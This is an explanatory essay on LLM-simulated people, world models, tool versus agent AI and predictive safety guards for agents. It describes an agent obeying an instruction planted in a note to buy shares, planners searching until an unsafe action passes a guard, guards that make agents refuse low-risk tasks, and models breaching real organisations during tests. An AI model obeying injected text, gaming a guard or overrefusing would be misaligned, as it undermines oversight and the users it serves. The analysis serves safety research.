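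Park and colleagues' simulations captured individuals better. When given both sources, their answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. Their newer language model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and got their best results with GPT-4.1. The tasks also differed, since Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, whereas many of the Columbia studies used material new to both the twins and their human counterparts.

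The evidence on political bias is also mixed. DAPLab, a Columbia research lab, reports that richer descriptions of a person made simulated opinions more progressive, while Park and colleagues found almost no overall shift to the left or right.

### How averages can be right when individuals are wrong

Someone choosing a message for a large audience needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between the average response with the message and the average without it. They may not need to predict any individual's answer.

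Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group. If a simulator predicts the exact group average for every person, its predictions have a correlation of only 0.1 with individual answers, but it gets the treatment effect exactly right. In a real experiment with 1,000 people per group, individual differences mostly cancel out, and the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.07 points.

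The Columbia twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about as inaccurate as a survey of ten people. But an error that is the same with and without the message cancels out when the two averages are compared, as it does when a simulator ranks plans.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tests how well GPT-4 predicts treatment effects. The published version covers 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, the researchers gave GPT-4 the design of each experiment, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions.

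In the working paper, which had a slightly different set of effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. The published study found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. Its predictions were also good for experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so memorization can't explain those results.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect doesn't change which message ranks first, but it can make a message that loses money seem worth sending. If a leaflet costs $1 and the simulator predicts $1.50 in extra donations, the real figure may be $0.75.

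GPT-4 did worse on 15 megastudies, which test many treatments side by side, though it still matched experts' combined forecasts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) examines experiments on behaviour outside surveys. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, the model chose the right outcome about 78% of the time across 319 field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender or conducted outside Western countries.

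### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often validate simulated people by checking whether their answers resemble those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that this resemblance was a weak guide to how accurately the same simulations estimated treatment effects. In an extreme case, a simulator that repeats each person's answer from last month will produce a realistic average and spread and distinguish individuals well, but it will also predict that no message ever changes anyone's mind.

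The more common error is predicting effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of validation methods, notes that language models produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model.

Park and colleagues' five experiments included such a case. The real participants showed no significant effect, but simulations from demographics showed a positive one and simulations from survey answers a negative one. Simulations that included the interview correctly showed none. Across the five experiments, simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92 when the simulations used both sources, but five experiments are too few to establish how general this is. The simulated effects were 4.9 times too large at the median. A researcher who planned an experiment using an effect inflated that much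 would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed, because the required number falls with the square of the effect size.

Training language models on individual responses from past experiments can improve their simulations of people, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* examines how to combine simulated answers with real ones, because simulated answers alone are unreliable.

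The benefit of combining twins with a survey depends on how strongly the twins' answers correlate with people's. Suppose a researcher surveys 200 people and has twins of them and of many others. The researcher can use the twins to correct for chance differences between the 200 and the wider population. With the best weighting and a correlation of r, the survey becomes as precise as one with 200/(1 − r²) people. That is 208 people at the Columbia study's average correlation of 0.20, and about 310 at 0.6.

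### Searching for the best message

A planner can also use simulated people to choose among many messages or to write new ones. If predicted and real effects have a correlation of 0.85, the selection example for simulator errors implies that choosing the message with the highest predicted effect from a fixed list achieves, on average, 85% of the gain a perfect simulator would give. Hewitt and colleagues used their archives to assess this kind of selection among treatments that researchers had already designed and tested on people.

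Writing new messages to raise the simulated score is riskier. The planner can keep changing the wording until it finds a message that scores well in the simulation but doesn't persuade real people. Adding more simulated people does little to prevent this, because they all run on the same language model and share many of its errors.

The messages may also become less like those in past experiments. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. Under new conditions, some predictions were far off or reversed the true relationship, and standard validation did not reveal the problem.

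The known biases of simulated people suggest which messages a planner would misjudge. Suppose a bank is considering a plain notice to customers about its fees. If the simulated customers already know every fee, the notice has no effect on them, and the planner rejects it. Real customers who didn't know about the fees might have changed accounts. The bank never discovers this mistake because it never sends the notice, just as the delivery robot never tries the lift.

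To test this directly, researchers could have a planner optimise messages on simulated people, then send the highest-scoring messages to randomly chosen real people. Other groups should receive early messages from the search or messages written by experts. If the simulated score keeps rising during the search while the real effect levels off or falls, the planner is exploiting the simulator, as gradient search did in the ant maze.

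### When people adapt to the policy

Even accurate data on past behaviour can mislead a planner, because people may change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who applied it to economic policy in 1976. Ragnar Frisch had presented the argument in 1938.

Suppose a shop sells 100 jars of coffee a week at $10 each, and each jar costs the shop $2. It has occasionally held a surprise sale at $8, which raised the number sold that week to 150. Its profit was $800 in a normal week and $900 in a sale week. A planner trained on these data recommends a sale every fourth week and predicts a profit of $3,300 over four weeks, compared with $3,200 without a sale.

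Once the sales are regular, customers learn to wait for them. If customers shift 20 jars of purchases from each normal week to the sale week, the shop sells 80 jars in each of three weeks and 210 in the fourth. Its profit is 3 × 80 × $8 + 210 × $6 = $3,180, less than if it never held a sale. The old data correctly showed the effect of a surprise sale, but they included no regular sales for customers to anticipate.

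Simulated customers could in principle handle this better than a model of past sales, because a planner can tell them about the schedule and ask when they would buy. But their answers must be fairly accurate, since the schedule is profitable only if customers shift fewer than about 17 jars' worth of purchases each week. The Columbia twins were more likely than real people to choose online content strategically to influence later recommendations. Simulated shoppers with the same bias would wait for sales more often than real ones, and the planner might reject a schedule that would have made money.

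Past data can mislead even when nobody anticipates anything. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* warns that a digital twin can predict outcomes well under the treatments doctors have been choosing and still be wrong about a different treatment policy. For instance, if doctors gave a drug mainly to frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, the drug will look more harmful than it is.

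A randomised trial solves the doctors' problem, because chance decides who gets the drug. The shop could also run a trial by introducing regular sales in a few randomly chosen branches. But the trial would have to last several months, because in the first weeks customers would still treat each sale as a surprise.

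## Whether a passive simulator plus search is an agent

A simulator only answers questions about what would follow from an action. Some researchers therefore hope that very capable predictors could be safer than agents, which pursue goals. The argument against relying on a predictor's passivity has four steps:

1. A predictor pursues no goal.
2. A short program can search its predictions for actions that reach a goal.
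3. Together, the program and the predictor select actions for their consequences.
4. The predictor's passivity therefore does not make the whole system passive.

In a tomato greenhouse, the roof vents can open by any whole percentage from 0 to 100. A predictor estimates tomorrow's highest temperature for a given setting. A program runs the predictor on all 101 settings and picks the one whose prediction is closest to 22 °C. The predictor contains no preference for 22 °C, because that target is set in the program. If someone changes the target to 45 °C, the program will use the same predictor to pick a setting that kills the tomatoes.

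V-JEPA 2 works in much the same way: the goal comes from the user's photograph, not from the world model.

### When predictions change what happens

A world model that only reports the effects of a given action pursues no goal. This claim is harder to defend when people act on the model's predictions. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that Google Maps only lists routes, but so many drivers follow them that the program changes the traffic.

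Suppose that predicting a bank's failure would make its customers withdraw their money, while predicting its survival would reassure them. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. If developers keep retraining the predictor on outcomes that its own forecasts influenced, training may favour forecasts that make events easier to predict. One remedy is to have the predictor forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and to train it only on cases where nobody did.

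A predictor can also imitate an agent. A language model trained to continue human text can predict what a person with a certain goal would do next. If a program carries out that prediction, the predictor serves as a policy. Gwern considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

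### How good the predictions must be

The search program can be short, but for long plans it needs a policy or a sampling method to generate promising candidates. It also needs a goal it can measure in the predicted outcome. Accurate predictions are not enough, since language-model agents often failed to benefit from an exact simulator.

With poor predictions, the combination is less competent but still not passive. The delivery robot that kept driving up the wet ramp chose the ramp for the consequences it predicted, and its predictions were wrong. A system with a bad world model can therefore be an agent and still achieve little or cause unintended damage.

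### Tool AI and who carries out the action

The four steps do not specify who carries out the chosen action. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used this to distinguish tools from agents. In his account, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then executes the action, while a tool shows a person the result, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives.

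Google Maps was Karnofsky's main example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings. He saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because displaying a result does not involve maximising anything. He also argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all modern software.

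By this definition, a simulator plus search becomes an agent only when something executes its choice. In the greenhouse, that takes one more line of code, which sends the chosen setting to a motor instead of a screen.

The safety of a tool then depends on the person who reads its suggestions. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI to "prevent human suffering" and getting two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but real plans are seldom so easy to judge. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

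*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan makes good use of everything the AI's owner has, including the AI itself. A tool AI may therefore recommend that its owner let it act. This argument holds even if the AI doesn't want anything, and the owner can still refuse.

Gwern's main reply is that people will choose agents anyway, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. The plasma controller at TCV acts too quickly for anyone to approve each setting, so people can only approve the controller beforehand.

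Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. The argument is convincing for experiments, as EMPIRIC's tests of its own simulator showed. But some of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image a network should process most. These can improve a predictor without giving it control over the outside world.

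Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* calls Karnofsky's design a "planning Oracle". Karnofsky had claimed that tool AI should be the default expectation. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky answered that tool AI is not trivial to build, and that it is not obvious that developers should or will build general AI this way. V-JEPA 2 and WebDreamer support part of each side's case. Both keep prediction separate from choice, as Karnofsky expected, but they carry out the chosen action without asking a person.

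### LeCun's explicit costs

LeCun's design for autonomous machines, from which JEPAs come, deliberately combines a world model with search to make an agent, and uses explicit costs to try to control it. A perception module estimates the current state, the world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The designers set one part of the cost, and learning can't change it. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

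Engineers can read and change an explicit penalty more easily than the weights of a policy network. But a penalty for causing harm works only if the world model predicts the harm. Suppose a robot's planner assigns a penalty of 1 point per minute of work and 1,000 points for injuring someone. A shortcut past a person saves two minutes but has a 1% chance of causing an injury, so the planner should add 10 points and reject the shortcut. If the world model predicts a 0.1% chance, the planner adds only 1 point and takes the shortcut. A larger injury penalty would correct this case, but not one where the model predicts no risk at all.

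### Why general agents must contain a world model

Not every agent has a separate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must nevertheless have learned one. An outsider can recover it from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside the network. The proof makes these assumptions:

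- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random.
- It accepts goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including a choice between two such sequences.
- For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, where f is its failure rate.

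To recover a probability, the method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The robot will push the door ten times, and must choose in advance whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. At r = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. At r = 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more pushes would narrow that range.

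For an imperfect agent, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

With P = 50%, f = 10% and n = 100, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. With n = 10,000, it is at most 0.7 points. Relative to P, the bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.1%, the error at n = 100 can be almost 0.5 points, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be good at reaching its goals without having learned how often a rare accident happens.

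The result also doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. An agent that only has to pick the door more likely to open will make the same choice whether the two doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 60% and 10%.

In a test with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered models that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that can't observe everything or that choose partly at random. The model recoverable from partly random agents is less accurate.

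None of this proves the converse, that anything containing a world model is an agent. As Richens and colleagues describe it, planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, while their method uses a policy and its goal to find a world model. A world model alone doesn't determine a goal or a policy. The theorem also shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

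The result supports the second step of the argument about passive predictors, because an accurate model can help find good policies for any well-defined goal. Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting models from capable agents to make those agents safer. But such a model may be least accurate about rare accidents, which are the most important events to predict in a safety check.

### Scientist AI and Guaranteed Safe AI

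Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. One part of the system generates theories to explain the available data and estimates how probable each is, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system would explain and predict, but have no goals of its own.

Scientist AI could also check other systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Using several theories can change the decision. Suppose a theory with a probability of 90% predicts no harm, while another with a probability of 10% predicts a 50% chance of harm. The combined risk is 5%, so a limit of 1% blocks the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

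Even if the predictor has no goals, anyone with enough access can add a search program that asks it about the effects of thousands of actions and uses the answers to choose one. The proposal therefore also needs limits on who may ask questions and how many they may ask. When Scientist AI checks another agent's actions, the whole system still acts, but that agent supplies the goal and the proposed actions.

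David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024 to provide stronger evidence. It has a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model had only sound brackets, the kitchen shelf with a hidden crack would pass verification even with a flawless proof. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm over 100 steps, but the world model can misplace up to 0.01% of the probability at each step. The real chance of harm is then at most 0.1% + 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1%, by the method behind the tight simulation bound. With an error of 0.1% per step, the limit rises to 9.6%. Both limits depend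 on the worst-case error, which tests on recorded data can't establish.

### SeerGuard

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted consequences to block the actions of phone agents. The system first rejects openly harmful requests. Then, before each action, a model with 8 billion parameters takes the screenshot and the proposed action, predicts the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. One "unsafe" label ends the task without a retry.

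In one example, an agent opens a note containing an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares, which the user never asked for. SeerGuard stops the agent when it tries to open the trading app, while the model SeerGuard was built on lets it continue.

The researchers tested three agents on 150 high-risk tasks, which an agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk tasks. The percentages below follow from the paper's combined scores. Each cell gives the rate without SeerGuard, then with it.

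| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two-thirds of the harmful completions, but also made the agents much less useful. Most of the protection came from checking actions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, screening requests alone only reduced harmful completions to 38%, because most of the dangerous requests looked harmless.

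A separate test used recordings of 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs. SeerGuard's model flagged 81 of the unsafe runs (79%) and about 41 of the safe ones (40%). If those rates held in ordinary use and one run in 100 were unsafe, about one alarm in 50 would be for an unsafe run.

Learning to predict phone screens was not enough to make a model good at detecting unsafe runs. A model trained this way, but without the safety training, detected 51% of them, while its base model detected 64%. The share of alarms that were correct was almost the same for both models.

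### When predicted risks don't improve decisions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of guard. It checks each proposed action, and if it blocks one, the agent revises the action and resubmits it. The table compares agents with and without this guard. The office score, out of 100, measures how well an agent respected limits on tools, files and information. The household figure is the share of simulated tasks that the agent completed and the benchmark confirmed as safe.

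| Agent | Office, no guard | Office, guard | Household, no guard | Household, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The guard made all four agents safer in the office tasks but only Gemini safer in the household tasks. The guard also made the models process about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks. In separate tests, several predictors missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy could stay fairly high because most actions were harmless.

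Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions that the guard gave to Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks. Irrelevant explanations raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the task-completion score by 10.5. With inverted predictions, the safety score was 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence that the predictions were useful.

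The researchers also replaced the predictor with a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment in which they could run each proposed action. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with the learned predictor. Knowing the exact result of one action did not prevent later violations. Testing actions in a simulation is safe only if the simulation is sealed off from real systems. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

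Guards can also miss harm that comes from failing to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing guards mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. An agent that unlocks a door for a delivery and never locks it again may take no forbidden action. A guard that only blocks actions can't make the agent go back and lock the door, and one that ends the task after the delivery would leave it unlocked.

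### Judging proposals or searching for one that passes

SeerGuard judges an action that an agent proposed for other reasons, and its verdict is final. Letting the agent revise a blocked action can make the agent more useful. *SafePred* (2026), an earlier guard for computer-using agents, describes this as a shift from passive filtering to exploring safe actions. But each new attempt is another chance for the guard to approve an unsafe action.

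Suppose a guard misses 20% of unsafe actions, and an agent keeps proposing different unsafe ways to do its task. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe action gets through is 20% after one try, 49% after three and 89% after ten. A guard that recognises the same plan in different words would do better. If the guard explains why it blocked an action, the explanation could help the agent find a safer plan or one that hides the danger.

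A guard is much more likely to let an unsafe action through when a planner searches for actions it will approve. If the guard wrongly passes one unsafe action in 1,000, an agent that proposes three unsafe actions will rarely get one approved. A planner that checks 10,000 will find about ten that pass, and if those achieve the goal faster than the safe options, it will choose one of them. The predictor therefore needs to be more reliable when a planner optimises against it than when it only ranks a few plans from another source, as is also true of planning toward a goal image. Training an agent to win the guard's approval creates the same problem, because training reinforces whatever the guard passes.

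If an agent can retry without limit, the guard's verdict becomes part of the score in a search, much like the target temperature in the greenhouse program. Developers can limit this by allowing few retries, keeping the guard's verdicts out of the agent's training and sending repeated refusals to a person.
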